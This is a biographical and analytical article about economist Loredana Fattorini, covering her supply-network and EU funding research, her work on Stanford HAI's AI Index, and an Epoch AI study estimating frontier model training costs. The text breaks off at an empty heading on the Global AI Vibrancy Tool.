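# Loredana Fattorini: from applied economics to the Stanford AI Index

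## Education and economic research before Stanford

Loredana Fattorini is an Italian-trained applied economist at Stanford University who works on measuring artificial intelligence. Stanford HAI's staff page *Loredana Fattorini* lists her as AI Index Research Manager. HAI is the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, and its AI Index project publishes a yearly data report on AI research, performance, economics, policy and public opinion. Fattorini has also worked on a tool that ranks countries by AI activity, and she wrote a study with Epoch AI on the cost of training the largest AI models. Epoch AI is a research organisation that keeps databases of notable AI models and the computing power used to train them.

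Before Stanford, Fattorini studied what firms buy, what they own and how productive they are. According to Stanford University's profile *Loredana Fattorini*, she earned a bachelor's degree in economics and business from the University of Pisa in 2012 and a master's in economics from Pisa and the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in 2014, both with honours. She completed her PhD at the IMT School for Advanced Studies Lucca in 2018, supervised by Armando Rungi, an economist who studies multinational companies.

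Fattorini's publicly available 2018 thesis, *Production networks, firm productivity and geography*, contains three studies in 174 pages. One ranks the inputs that an industry depends on, and another examines European Union regional funding and manufacturers' productivity. In the third, she applied DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups densely packed points and leaves stray points unclustered, to firms' locations. She then examined whether firms' chances of survival differed between the industrial clusters and more isolated areas.

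Papers from the first two studies are joint work, and the order of names on them is little evidence of who did what. Fattorini is listed first on two of the working papers, but their names are in alphabetical order. On the later supply network papers, which don't use alphabetical order, Rungi is listed first and is the corresponding author.

### Ranking inputs in a supply network

In *The Organization of Global Supply Networks* (2017), Fattorini, Rungi and Zhu proposed an index that scores how relevant any input is to a given output, counting its role as an input to other inputs. Economists who study global production often treat it as a chain from raw materials and design to the consumer, and give each industry a number for its position, its "upstreamness" or "downstreamness". Fattorini and her coauthors argued that this approach leaves out several features of real production.

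That working paper was almost certainly the first stage of a project that ran for several more years. A year later, *Measuring the Input Rank in Global Supply Networks* (Rungi and Fattorini, 2018) presented the same kind of index and tested it on a sample of the same size, 20,489 American parent companies. The economist Kenan Huremović then joined the project, and the article appeared under that title in *The World Economy* (Rungi, Fattorini and Huremović, 2023). Zhen Zhu was no longer an author, but the three thank Zhu in the acknowledgements to a late manuscript as someone "who participated to discussions at the onset of our project".

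They use the carmaker Audi to show why a chain is the wrong picture. Audi has 1,535 direct suppliers in 45 countries, including Brembo, an Italian brake maker, and the Japanese subsidiary of Bosch. Garrett Motion, a Swiss producer of stamped and cast parts, sells to both of these suppliers and to Audi itself. It therefore appears at least three times in Audi's network, once as a direct supplier and twice as an indirect one, so it has no single place in a chain.

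The same thing happens across whole economies. Rungi and Fattorini used the American input-output tables for 2002, which record what each of 425 industries buys from the others. The tables contain 51,768 links between industries, or 28.6% of all possible links, and the average path from one industry to another is only 1.7 links long. On a standard downstreamness scale from 0 to 1, car manufacturing scores 0.999, which places it right next to the consumer. Research and development, at 0.504, and wholesale trade, at 0.666, fall in the middle, although most people would put research at the start of a business and distribution at the end. This happens because firms use both at many stages, and the scale reduces all of those uses to one number.

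The alternative, which Rungi and Fattorini call the Input Rank, adapts PageRank, the method that Sergey Brin and Larry Page devised for ordering web pages by the links between them. Imagine a producer who wants to know which suppliers matter and starts making phone calls. She rings a supplier, then one of that supplier's suppliers, and so on, choosing more often the inputs that each firm buys more of. After every call she carries on up the network with probability α. With probability 1 − α she gives up, returns to headquarters and starts again. The Input Rank of an industry is the share of her time that she spends there in the long run:

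π = (1 − α)(I − αD)⁻¹h

Here π is the list of scores, one for each industry. D is a table in which each column shows how one industry divides its purchases among the others, so every column adds up to 1. I is the identity matrix, and h is a column with a 1 in the row of the producer who makes the calls and zeros elsewhere. Written out as a series, the formula is (1 − α)(h + αDh + α²D²h + …). It adds up every route from the producer to a supplier, multiplying a route's weight by α for each step.

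A small invented economy shows what this does. Suppose there are only three industries, and they divide their purchases like this:

| Share of purchases going to | Vehicle makers | Steel mills | Freight firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Steel | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Freight | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |

Judged by direct purchases, steel matters more to vehicle makers than freight does, by 0.6 to 0.4. If α is 0.5, and v, s and f are the scores of vehicles, steel and freight from the vehicle maker's point of view, the formula becomes three equations: v = 0.5 + 0.5f, s = 0.3v and f = 0.2v + 0.5s. Solving them gives v ≈ 0.61, s ≈ 0.18 and f ≈ 0.21. The vehicle maker's own score is high because every search starts there. Freight now scores higher than steel because steel mills need freight too.

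However, freight ranks higher in this economy only when α is above one third. Below that, the producer gives up too early for the indirect route to matter. Rungi and Fattorini used 0.5 for their main rankings and reported that their findings held when they changed α, but there was no strong reason in the 2018 theory to choose any particular value.

The later versions dealt with this by changing what the index means. In the next version of the paper, Rungi, Fattorini and Huremovic (2020) replaced the phone calls with a measure of how far trouble in one input market would raise a buyer's costs. An industry that spends mostly on purchased inputs passes on much more of a shock from its suppliers than one that spends mostly on wages. In the late manuscript, the score of input h for industry k is the entry in row h and column k of (I − GA)⁻¹. G holds the same purchase shares as D, and A holds the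 share of each industry's total costs that goes on purchased inputs. A replaces the arbitrary α with shares that anyone can read off the input-output tables and that can differ between industries. If purchased inputs make up half of costs in all three invented industries, the new scores are double the old ones. The freight score is then 0.42, so when freight becomes 1% less productive, the vehicle maker's marginal cost rises by about 0.42%.

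This makes the index similar to the Leontief inverse, an old tool economists use to calculate everything an industry requires, directly and indirectly. Rungi and colleagues show that the two coincide under perfect competition and differ otherwise because their index accounts for the markups firms charge. In the American data, the rank correlation between the two is moderate, at 0.59.

Services dominate the results. In the 2018 version, the three highest-ranked inputs, averaged over all American industries, were the management of companies, wholesale trade and real estate. The same three lead the later list, with real estate first. The change in formula affects the lower ranks more, with oil and gas extraction rising from thirteenth to fourth.

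Rungi and Fattorini then tested whether the index could predict vertical integration, a company's ownership of its suppliers. Their data covered 20,489 parent companies that controlled 154,836 affiliates around the world. They found that parents were more likely to have brought an input in-house if it had a higher Input Rank, even after controlling for upstreamness and downstreamness. They suggest that a company buys a central supplier to protect itself from disruption. That is plausible, but the test shows a correlation, not a motive. The scores also describe industries rather than individual suppliers, so they cannot show a triangle like Audi, Brembo and Garrett Motion. Rungi and Fattorini also expect broadly defined industries to rank too high.

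### EU funding and the productivity of firms

Fattorini's other main study concerned cohesion policy, the European Union's spending to narrow the economic gaps between its regions. The EU put about €400 billion into it between 2014 and 2020, according to *Reshaping the Economy*, Fritz and van der List's 2025 study of the policy in Italy. Researchers had often judged the policy by region-wide figures such as GDP per head. Fattorini and her co-authors, Mahdi Ghodsi and Rungi, wanted to look within regions, where both efficient and inefficient firms operate.

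In *Cohesion Policy Meets Heterogeneous Firms*, Fattorini, Ghodsi and Rungi (2020) estimated the total factor productivity of 273,500 European manufacturing firms, meaning how much each produced beyond what its labour, capital and other inputs account for. They matched these estimates to European Regional Development Fund spending in each firm's region, such as Tuscany. Funding for research and development was associated with improving productivity, but funding for general business support was not. The link with research funding was strongest in the quarter of firms that were least productive for their region. The researchers considered this consistent with the policy's aim of making weaker and smaller firms more competitive.

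In their working paper, Fattorini, Ghodsi and Rungi (2018) reported that funding for business support "correlates with negative productivity growth rates". In the journal article, they made the weaker, safer claim that such funding had no positive association with productivity growth.

Neither version shows that the money caused the change. Cohesion funds go mainly to poor regions, which differ from rich ones in many ways that also affect productivity. The regions also design their own spending programmes, within EU limits. A region that spends heavily on research may already have good universities and firms that would have improved anyway, while one that spends on business support may be trying to rescue firms in decline. Because the match is by region, the comparison is between firms in places with more and less funding, not between firms that did and did not receive a grant. The result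 for the least productive quarter may also arise because firms at the bottom have the most room to catch up.

Sarah Fritz and Catherine van der List got around the first of these problems by using errors in GDP estimates. The EU sets a region's funding largely by its GDP per head, and statisticians' estimates of GDP contain errors, usually below 10% but sometimes as large as 30%. These errors can change how much a region receives. In the 2014–2020 period, a region whose estimate came out above 75% of the EU average received at most 40% of what it would have had as a "less developed" region. The errors are unrelated to how a local economy is about to perform, so they distribute funding somewhat like a lottery. Fritz and van der List simulated how much funding each Italian commuting zone could have expected, then compared zones that had similar expectations but received different amounts.

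More funding probably slowed aggregate productivity growth, with a 1% increase leading to a 0.0636% decrease over a seven-year funding period. The funded firms tended to be among the more productive, and their own productivity hardly changed. But they were shorter of cash after their projects and slowed their hiring, so a larger share of workers ended up in less productive firms. Manufacturing, the sector Fattorini and her colleagues studied, drove this loss.

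The two studies do not flatly contradict each other. Fritz and van der List cover one country and all kinds of cohesion spending, and they measure output per worker across a whole local economy. The earlier study covers firms across Europe and separates research funding from the rest, so research grants may help even if the average euro does not. Still, Fritz and van der List have stronger causal evidence and found no average productivity gain within firms, which gives readers more reason to doubt the 2020 article as evidence that EU funding makes firms more productive. Their findings also complicate the article's advice to policymakers. Fattorini and colleagues rightly argued that regional totals hide what happens to individual firms, but the Italian loss came from workers moving between firms, which a study of each firm's productivity on its own would miss.

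### Vienna and online retail

Fattorini also held two posts outside Lucca before she joined HAI. She was a visiting researcher at the Vienna Institute for International Economic Studies, where she worked on the competitiveness of European firms in a project funded by the Austrian National Bank. The institute published the 2018 version of the cohesion study in its working paper series. She also worked as a data analyst at a fast-growing e-commerce startup that managed online sales for Europe's largest food retail cooperative.

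Stanford University lists no work on AI policy in Fattorini's career before HAI. As a doctoral student, she gave her interests as international trade, value chains, microeconometrics and the use of network analysis in economics. She did use machine learning in her thesis, as a tool for studying where firms are and whether they survive.

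## Her work on the AI Index annual report

Fattorini joined the AI Index between March 2022 and April 2023. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022), published that March, does not list her among the staff or contributors. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), published thirteen months later, lists her as the project's research associate. There seems to be no public account of how HAI recruited her.

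Nestor Maslej was research associate before Fattorini and had become research manager and editor in chief by the 2023 edition. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) and *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025) both list Fattorini as research associate. She was research manager by April 2026, when Stanford HAI published its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026).

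| Edition | Research manager | Editor in chief | Research associate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Daniel Zhang | Daniel Zhang | Nestor Maslej |
| 2023–2025 | Nestor Maslej | Nestor Maslej | Loredana Fattorini |
| 2026 | Loredana Fattorini | Sha Sajadieh | none |

Fattorini's post as research manager was, at least on paper, smaller than it had been under Zhang and Maslej, who had combined it with the editorship. In 2026 the editorship went to Sha Sajadieh, who was new to the staff list. In May 2026, Fattorini's Stanford University profile still listed her as a research associate. It describes her main tasks as preparing the annual report and developing HAI's country ranking, the Global AI Vibrancy Tool.

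Her two editors in chief came from different backgrounds. Maslej rose through the project and managed the report and the country ranking, according to Rise of AI's conference biography, *Nestor Maslej*. Before taking charge of the AI Index, Sajadieh spent nearly a decade in product leadership at companies such as Google and Netflix, according to Stanford University's *Sha Sajadieh*. Maslej stayed on in 2026 as an affiliated researcher and was credited in five of the nine chapters.

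Another affiliated researcher, Lapo Santarlasci, is an economics PhD student at the IMT School in Lucca, where Fattorini earned her own doctorate. Santarlasci first appears in the 2024 edition, credited in the policy chapter. By 2026, Santarlasci was credited in four chapters and was the sixth-named author. The shared school may explain how Santarlasci joined the project, but the reports don't confirm this.

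### How an edition is made

The AI Index takes some of its numbers from outside organisations and collects others itself. When announcing six new members, Stanford HAI (2026) wrote that a steering committee of academics and industry experts "leads" the report. Sajadieh manages the report's direction and development alongside the committee. It is unclear from either description who chooses the topics or makes the final decisions about the text.

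In 2026 HAI thanked Epoch AI and six companies for data: GitHub, Lightcast, LinkedIn, McKinsey, Quid and Zeki. Such partners can shape a figure considerably before the AI Index team sees it. For the 2023 edition's investment figures, NetBase Quid (now Quid) searched its database for companies whose business descriptions or websites contained "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning". About 7,500 of them had received more than $1.5 million over the previous ten years, and an algorithm selected the 7,000 that seemed most relevant.

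From this data, Stanford HAI reported that private investment in AI fell 26.7% in 2022, to $91.9 billion. This kind of search can miss a company that uses AI heavily but describes itself in other words, and can include one that has only added "AI" to its website.

The staff gather other figures themselves. For the same edition, they counted mentions of AI in the parliamentary records of 81 countries and searched the web for national AI strategies. They also tracked policy papers from 55 organisations, up from 36 the year before, and sorted them into 17 topics.

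The authors then write the chapters. In 2024, Stanford HAI said that people wrote the original copy, then used ChatGPT and Claude to tighten and copy-edit it. The 2026 edition carries a similar notice. HAI also posts data from the report and high-resolution copies of every chart online, so readers can redraw a chart or reuse its numbers.

### Counting the world's AI laws

HAI describes in unusual detail one of the staff's own measures, the 2023 count of AI laws. The team tried to cover every country and ended up with 127 whose legislative databases they could search online. They used "country" loosely, including Guam, Greenland, the Isle of Man and the Cayman Islands.

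The team searched the full text of bills in each database for the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the local language. If a database allowed searches only by title, they used the website's general search function instead. They kept a bill if the national legislature had passed it between 2016 and 2022 and it had become law, for example with a president's signature or royal assent. They excluded laws that the country had since repealed and counted the rest by year.

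The annual total rose from 1 law in 2016 to 37 in 2022. Over the whole period, 31 countries passed 123 such laws. Of the 37 in 2022, the United States passed nine, Spain five, the Philippines four, and thirteen other countries one or two each.

Every law counts once, however little it has to do with AI. One of the nine American laws, the AI Training Act, requires the government to offer AI training to the officials who manage its purchasing. One of the four from the Philippines sets up a commission to review the country's schools, and mentions AI as part of the technological change that education has to respond to. A Kyrgyz law on a business park for creative industries also counts because AI is among the industries the park should develop.

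The same rule may also undercount large laws. Stanford HAI warned that a single act can contain several separate measures on AI, and gave the American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 as an example. The count would exclude laws that restrict automated decisions without using the words "artificial intelligence", regulations issued by government agencies, and anything passed by a supranational body such as the European Union.

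The number 37 therefore measures how often legislators write about AI, and is a poor guide to how strictly they regulate it. HAI reasonably presented it as evidence that policymakers' interest was rising. The staff also counted mentions of AI in parliamentary records, which had grown nearly 6.5 times since 2016 but fell from 1,547 in 2021 to 1,340 in 2022.

The figure of 37 laws is also easy to misread next to the previous year's. In the 2022 edition, Stanford HAI found 18 AI laws passed in 2021, but it searched only 25 countries. The later search covered five times as many, so the higher count doesn't necessarily mean that AI lawmaking doubled in a year.

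The edition does not show whether Fattorini was responsible for this expansion. It was her first edition, and she had handled large datasets as an economist, but HAI credits 23 people for the chapter, including several students, a research fellow at Stanford Law School and three people from Govini, one of that year's data suppliers, without specifying which of them designed the search or carried it out.

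### What the credits show

HAI credits Fattorini in all 26 chapters of the 2023, 2024 and 2026 editions, eight in the first and nine in each of the others. She is the only member of the report's working staff credited in every chapter of those editions. The only other people credited in all of them are Ray Perrault, who has co-directed or co-chaired the project throughout, and Vanessa Parli. According to Stanford HAI's *Vanessa Parli*, Parli led HAI's "state of AI" reports, including this one, as its director of research while also sitting on the steering committee.

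Her contribution to each chapter is harder to establish, because HAI thanks the people on these lists for "data, analysis, advice, and expert commentary" without saying who provided which. The names are in roughly alphabetical order, with nine contributors listed for the 2024 chapter on responsible AI and 39 for the 2026 chapter on medicine. Perrault is credited in every chapter, presumably because of his job overseeing the whole report, so a record like that could mean analysing data for each chapter or just reading and commenting on the drafts.

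The order of authors is better evidence of her role. Fattorini is listed second in all four editions from 2023 to 2026, and unlike in her early economics papers, the order is not simply alphabetical. In 2023, Maslej and Fattorini came first, followed by ten others in alphabetical order and then the two co-directors. In 2026, she came after Sajadieh but before both co-chairs. This suggests that HAI lists the people who do most of the work on the report first, and that she has been one of the two main people producing it under both editors, though it doesn't show which analyses are hers.

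The 2024 and 2026 editions list contributors to the introduction separately, with four people in 2024 and five in 2026. Fattorini is on both lists, so she probably had some say in how the team presented the report as a whole.

### The question of independence

On the project's home page, *AI Index*, Stanford HAI calls the AI Index "an independent initiative". According to the introduction to the 2026 edition, independence matters because organisations with a stake in AI's success produce much of the data about it. HAI, a university institute, publishes the report under its own name, but people from AI companies help direct the report and companies supply a good part of its data.

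Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was co-director for the first two editions that Fattorini worked on, and still sat on the steering committee in April 2026. Four others among its 18 members had company affiliations that year: James Manyika at Google, Juan Carlos Niebles at Salesforce, Yoav Shoham at AI21 Labs and Terah Lyons at JPMorgan Chase. Niebles and Shoham were also affiliated with Stanford. All 18 members are authors of the report.

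By late November 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *People of AI Index*, Clark had moved to emeritus status. The committee again had a co-chair from an AI company, Silvio Savarese, the chief scientist of Salesforce Research.

These ties can look awkward. Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, co-wrote the 2026 report, and Stanford HAI listed among its main findings that Anthropic's best model led its nearest Chinese rival by just 2.7%. There is no sign that Clark had anything to do with that figure.

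The committee has also allowed findings that its members' employers are unlikely to have welcomed. One of the ten main findings in 2024 was that leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, tested their models against different benchmarks for responsible AI, which made the risks hard to compare. Two years later, the co-chairs wrote in their opening message that the leading companies were disclosing less, and that independent tests did not always confirm what developers reported. These findings are fairly good evidence that the companies don't control the report's conclusions, but weaker evidence that they don't control its choice of topics, because readers can't see what the committee left out.

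The AI Index's reliance on company data is a more serious weakness. In 2023 it used a survey by GitHub on whether Copilot, GitHub's own AI coding assistant, made programmers more productive and happier. GitHub emailed 17,420 people who had agreed to receive its messages and were already using Copilot in their daily programming. It received 2,047 answers that it could match with records of use, a response rate of about 12%. The sample excluded programmers who had tried Copilot and given it up, and users who liked it may have been more willing to reply. Stanford HAI described the survey's design in the appendix, but people who see only the result cannot allow for these limitations.

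The data that companies supply doesn't always make their line of business look good. The same edition took its figures on business adoption from McKinsey, a consultancy that advises firms on AI. McKinsey surveyed 1,492 people in 2022, and 744 of them said their organisation used AI in at least one function. Based on those figures, HAI reported that adoption had levelled off at between 50% and 60%. Even so, the AI Index team could not have checked the survey answers themselves, the way they could look up a law.

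Funding is harder to assess because the 2026 edition shows the logos of its "supporting partners", separately from those of its research partners, but gives no account of what each supporter contributes or on what terms. HAI can fairly call the report independent in the sense that its own team and committee decide what to publish. Its other 2026 claim, that the report offers an "independently sourced" picture of AI, is harder to accept because six of the seven organisations it thanks for data are companies.

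### Public statements

Fattorini has said very little in public about any of this, and she appears to have given her own views on AI in no widely available talk, interview or opinion article. Sajadieh, the editor in chief, is the project's more visible representative, and was the speaker when Bay Area Science advertised a public event on the 2026 report that May. The work featured on Fattorini's Stanford HAI page is a paper she wrote with six colleagues on the methods behind the country ranking.

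Fattorini comes closest to publishing a position in the introduction to the 2026 edition, which also credits Sajadieh, Parli and the two co-chairs. The five contributors argue that incomplete data becomes more harmful as AI spreads into classrooms, clinics and legislatures, and that "what we cannot yet measure matters just as much as what we can". Any of them could have written that sentence, but it fits her earlier argument, in the study of EU funding, that regional totals hide what happens to individual firms.

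## Estimating the cost of training frontier models with Epoch AI

Developers seldom disclose what it costs to train an AI model, so the AI Index staff began by estimating costs from the hardware and training time that developers reported. Where the training time was missing, the staff calculated it from the amount of computation and the speed of the chips. For the 2023 edition, Fattorini's first, they estimated that OpenAI's language model GPT-2 had cost about $50,000 to train in 2019 and Google's PaLM about $8 million in 2022. They labelled each figure as a mid-range estimate, a likely overestimate or a likely underestimate.

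HAI worked with Epoch AI on the training cost estimates in the 2024 edition. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-3 rose from $1.8 million to $4.3 million and the one for PaLM from $8 million to $12.4 million, while the estimate for Megatron-Turing NLG, another large language model, fell from $11.4 million to $6.4 million. HAI estimated that two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, cost $78 million and $191 million to train. All of these figures assume that the developer rented its chips at cloud prices.

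*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) expanded this work. Fattorini is the third author. The first version, from May 2024, was by Ben Cottier, Robi Rahman, Fattorini, Nestor Maslej and David Owen. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI joined them on the revised version. An AI Index grant supported the study. Rahman, who had contributed to the AI Index before joining Epoch AI, listed both as affiliations.

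Neither the paper nor its appendices list each author's contributions. HAI credits Cottier and Rahman with leading the cost research at Epoch AI, which also supplied the database of models and the earlier work on chip prices. Fattorini was therefore probably not the study's main designer. She comes before Maslej, the only other author based solely at Stanford, in the paper's author list, although Maslej's name comes first on the AI Index reports of those years. This order may mean she did more of Stanford's share of the work.

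### Three ways to count the cost

The simplest method is to ask what a training run, the computation that produces a finished model from data, would cost at rental prices:

cloud-price cost = price per chip-hour × chip-hours

A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. Cottier and colleagues matched each model to the cloud provider its developer most likely used, such as Microsoft Azure for OpenAI. They usually took the price for a three-year commitment, because quotes they requested showed that customers can negotiate well below the list price.

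However, most leading developers own their chips or rent them under private agreements. The researchers therefore preferred a second method, which counts how much value the hardware loses during the run. Chips lose value because newer ones offer more computation for the money. The researchers assumed a fall of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves a chip with about 72% of its value after one year. If t is the number of years between the hardware becoming available and the start of training, then:

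value at start = purchase cost × 10^(−0.14t)

amortized cost ≈ value at start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

Since 0.14 × ln 10 is about 0.32, each year of work by one chip uses up roughly 32% of its starting value. Suppose the chips are worth $10,000 each when training starts and the run takes one million chip-hours. At 8,760 hours per year, that is about 114 years of work for a single chip, so the amortized cost is about $368,000. A developer could finish the run in six weeks with 1,000 chips, but would first need $10 million worth of chips.

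The formula is a linear approximation. The exact exponential version gives about $361,000 for the six-week run, a negligible difference compared with the other uncertainties.

The purchase cost covers more than the chip. Servers multiply the price by about 1.64 on average, and the network that joins them multiplies it again by 1.23, so the hardware costs about twice as much as the chips alone. The researchers then added electricity:

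energy cost = electricity price × maximum power × share of that power used × data-centre overhead × chip-hours

In the same invented run, each chip and its share of the server draw at most 0.8 kilowatts. The study assumed a 75% average load and 10% overhead for graphics chips in the largest companies' data centres. With those figures and electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, energy adds about $53,000, bringing the total to $421,000. Renting the chips at $1 an hour each would cost $1 million.

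One weakness of the amortized method is that it counts the cost of chips only for the hours they spend on the final run. Chips also lose value while idle, and the company that owns them bears that loss. A cloud provider's prices have to cover idle time and leave a profit, which helps explain why the cloud estimates were about twice as high on average.

The third method covers the whole development of a model, including experiments, failed attempts and the pay of research staff. Cottier and colleagues multiplied the computation in the final run by a factor they estimated at between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. For staff, they multiplied the number of contributors by the share of their time spent on the model, their yearly pay and the length of the project. GPT-4 had 284 named contributors. The study's median assumptions were that each person spent a fifth of their time on the model and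 earned $330,000 a year including equity, which is equivalent to about 57 full-time workers at a total cost of $19 million a year.

### What the study found

Cottier and colleagues defined a frontier model as one that was among the ten most compute-intensive when it was released. They found enough data on 41 such models, released between late 2015 and the end of 2023. Amortized training costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling about every nine months. The cloud method gave nearly the same growth rate, a factor of 2.5 a year.

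In the first version, the researchers used up to 45 models and reported a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. The central estimate stayed at 2.4 when they revised the sample.

The cost of a single model is much less certain, partly because the word "cost" can mean several things:

| What the figure covers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Value the hardware lost in the final run, plus energy | $40 million |
| The final run at cloud prices | $78 million |
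| Value the hardware lost over the whole of development | $90 million |
| Buying the hardware | $800 million |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, which is well above both estimates for the final training run. He may have meant the whole project, since adding staff costs to the $90 million for its hardware gives a figure close to his.

Each amortized figure also has a wide margin of error. For models that ran on graphics chips, the researchers put the true cost at between 0.3 and 4 times their estimate, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. The growth rate is more reliable because an error that inflates every model's cost by the same proportion doesn't affect it. When the researchers assumed slower or faster depreciation, costs changed by 10% to 15% on average and the growth rate barely changed.

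The researchers could check their estimates against reported costs for only two models. BLOOM, built by an international collaboration, cost about $1.2 million to train, according to the project's budget. The amortized estimate was about $0.8 million and the cloud estimate $2 million. For OPT-175B, Meta's engineers recorded a rate of $2,500 an hour, which comes to $1.98 million for the run. The amortized estimate was $0.7 million and the cloud estimate $1.5 million. The amortized method, which the researchers preferred, was too low both times, although two models are a very small sample and both were cheap by frontier standards.

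Cottier and colleagues also left out the cost of data-centre buildings, the people who run them, interest on loans and training data. They relied on public information, which may give a skewed picture of such a secretive industry.

Research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of development costs in the four models that the team examined in full: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Energy accounted for only 2% to 6%. The staff figures depend heavily on lists of contributors, and 941 people were listed as contributors to Gemini Ultra. It had the highest staff share, 49%, which the researchers thought was unusually high.

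Later evidence suggests that the third method understated the cost of experiments. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that final runs took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending when they went public. Those shares imply that total spending was about 4 to 10 times the cost of the final runs, whereas Cottier and colleagues had estimated 1.2 to 4 times.

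The comparison is not exact, because a company's research budget includes basic research and models it never releases, while the 2024 study tried to estimate the cost of developing one model at a time. Even so, if experiments take several times more computing than the study assumed, staff's share of the cost would be smaller than the study's estimate of 29% to 49%.

### Two prices for Gemini Ultra

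The two methods give different answers about whether Gemini Ultra or GPT-4 cost more to train. At cloud prices, Gemini Ultra cost $191 million, well over twice as much as GPT-4. Its amortized cost was $30 million, less than GPT-4's $40 million.

The main reason is that Google trained Gemini Ultra on its own chips, called TPUs, which it rents out but does not sell, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what a TPU costs Google. For the fourth generation, their low figure was about $2,200, based on manufacturing costs, and their high figure was about $12,100, the price of a graphics chip with the same performance. They took the geometric mean, about $5,200. The cloud method instead starts from what Google charges its customers, which includes its profit.

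Using the high figure for the TPU's price would roughly double the amortized cost, to perhaps $60 million or $70 million. That is still about a third of the cloud estimate, so uncertainty about the price doesn't explain the whole gap. The amortized figure is the better guide to what training the model cost Google, even with a margin of error from a fifth of the estimate to five times it. A university training the same model on rented chips would have paid closer to $191 million.

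The TPU estimates may also make the headline growth rate of 2.4 times a year too low. Without the models trained on TPUs, the rate rises to about 3 times a year.

### The billion-dollar projection

Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. They began with GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and extended the trend for the 3.8 years that followed:

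$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion

At a growth rate of 2.0 times a year, the low end of the confidence interval, the result would be about $560 million, and at 2.9 it would be $2.3 billion. Uncertainty about GPT-4's cost widens the range further.

Our World in Data retrieved the study's dataset on 6 June 2024, three days after Epoch AI published a summary of the findings. The site's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2025) includes the dataset, with its projected costs up to 2027.

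The best available test of the projection is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimated that training it took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, at about $2 an hour, and cost $490 million. A calculation based on depreciation and power gave the same total. Extending the trend from GPT-4 to that date gives only about $300 million. Epoch AI based its estimate on xAI's public statements and called those statements vague.

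In the second half of 2026, at least a year after Grok 4 was trained, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charted the record costs in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and found that they had grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4, while the trend implied eighteenfold growth. The projection therefore looks too high for models whose costs outsiders can estimate.

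Outsiders may well be unable to estimate the cost of the most expensive model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training times or dataset sizes for several of their largest models, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of that year's AI Index. These companies can afford a billion-dollar training run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, although much of that presumably went on serving customers.

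Developers' forecasts have been less accurate than the trend. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that someone would spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year. According to Denain and Wu, OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on all the final runs behind its released models, including GPT-4.5. Amodei may have been thinking of another company or counting more than the final run.

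The AI Index has given less prominence to the dollar cost of training. Training costs are not among the highlights of Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025). The 2026 chapter, from Fattorini's first edition as research manager, covers computation, power and carbon emissions but has no section on training costs.

Falling disclosure is an obvious reason to stop estimating training costs, but training emissions are no easier to estimate. HAI estimated that training Grok 4 produced 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, while Epoch AI's estimate was about 154,000 tons.

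### Who can afford the frontier

Cottier and colleagues concluded from their cost estimates that only a few large companies and governments will be able to train frontier models if costs keep rising. They argued that this could make it easier for developers to coordinate on responsible development, but that a powerful technology might then have too little public oversight, and academics and the wider public less influence on it. They urged developers and policymakers to weigh these effects but proposed no particular policy.

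This argument is close to Fattorini's doctoral training, which included industrial organisation, the branch of economics that studies competition and barriers to entry. There is no evidence that she wrote it, however. HAI had already made the point more strongly in the 2024 AI Index, where it wrote that rising costs had effectively shut universities out of building leading models. Later figures are consistent with this, as Epoch AI's database of notable models for 2025 includes 87 from industry and one from academia.

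For a company new to the field, the most relevant number in the study may be the $800 million for GPT-4's hardware, because the company has to raise the purchase price before it can spread the cost over several years. It can avoid this by renting, if a cloud provider has enough chips to spare. Up-front costs have since grown much larger, and Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre needs $38 billion.

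High costs at the frontier don't necessarily keep other companies from coming close to it. Over about a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and Z.ai spent $216 million, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the leaders can copy what works and skip some expensive experiments, though both researchers consider the evidence from three companies inconclusive. If they are right, rising costs would do more to limit which companies lead the field than which can build a capable model some months later.

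The supposed advantage is harder to assess. Having fewer developers makes an agreement simpler to negotiate, but the cost estimates give no reason to think the remaining companies would want one, and they may race each other instead.

Cottier and colleagues also warned, in their Epoch AI summary *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), that funding could limit growth because developers would struggle to raise enough capital unless investors believed the returns would justify it. So far investors have kept paying. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026.

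## The Global AI Vibrancy Tool

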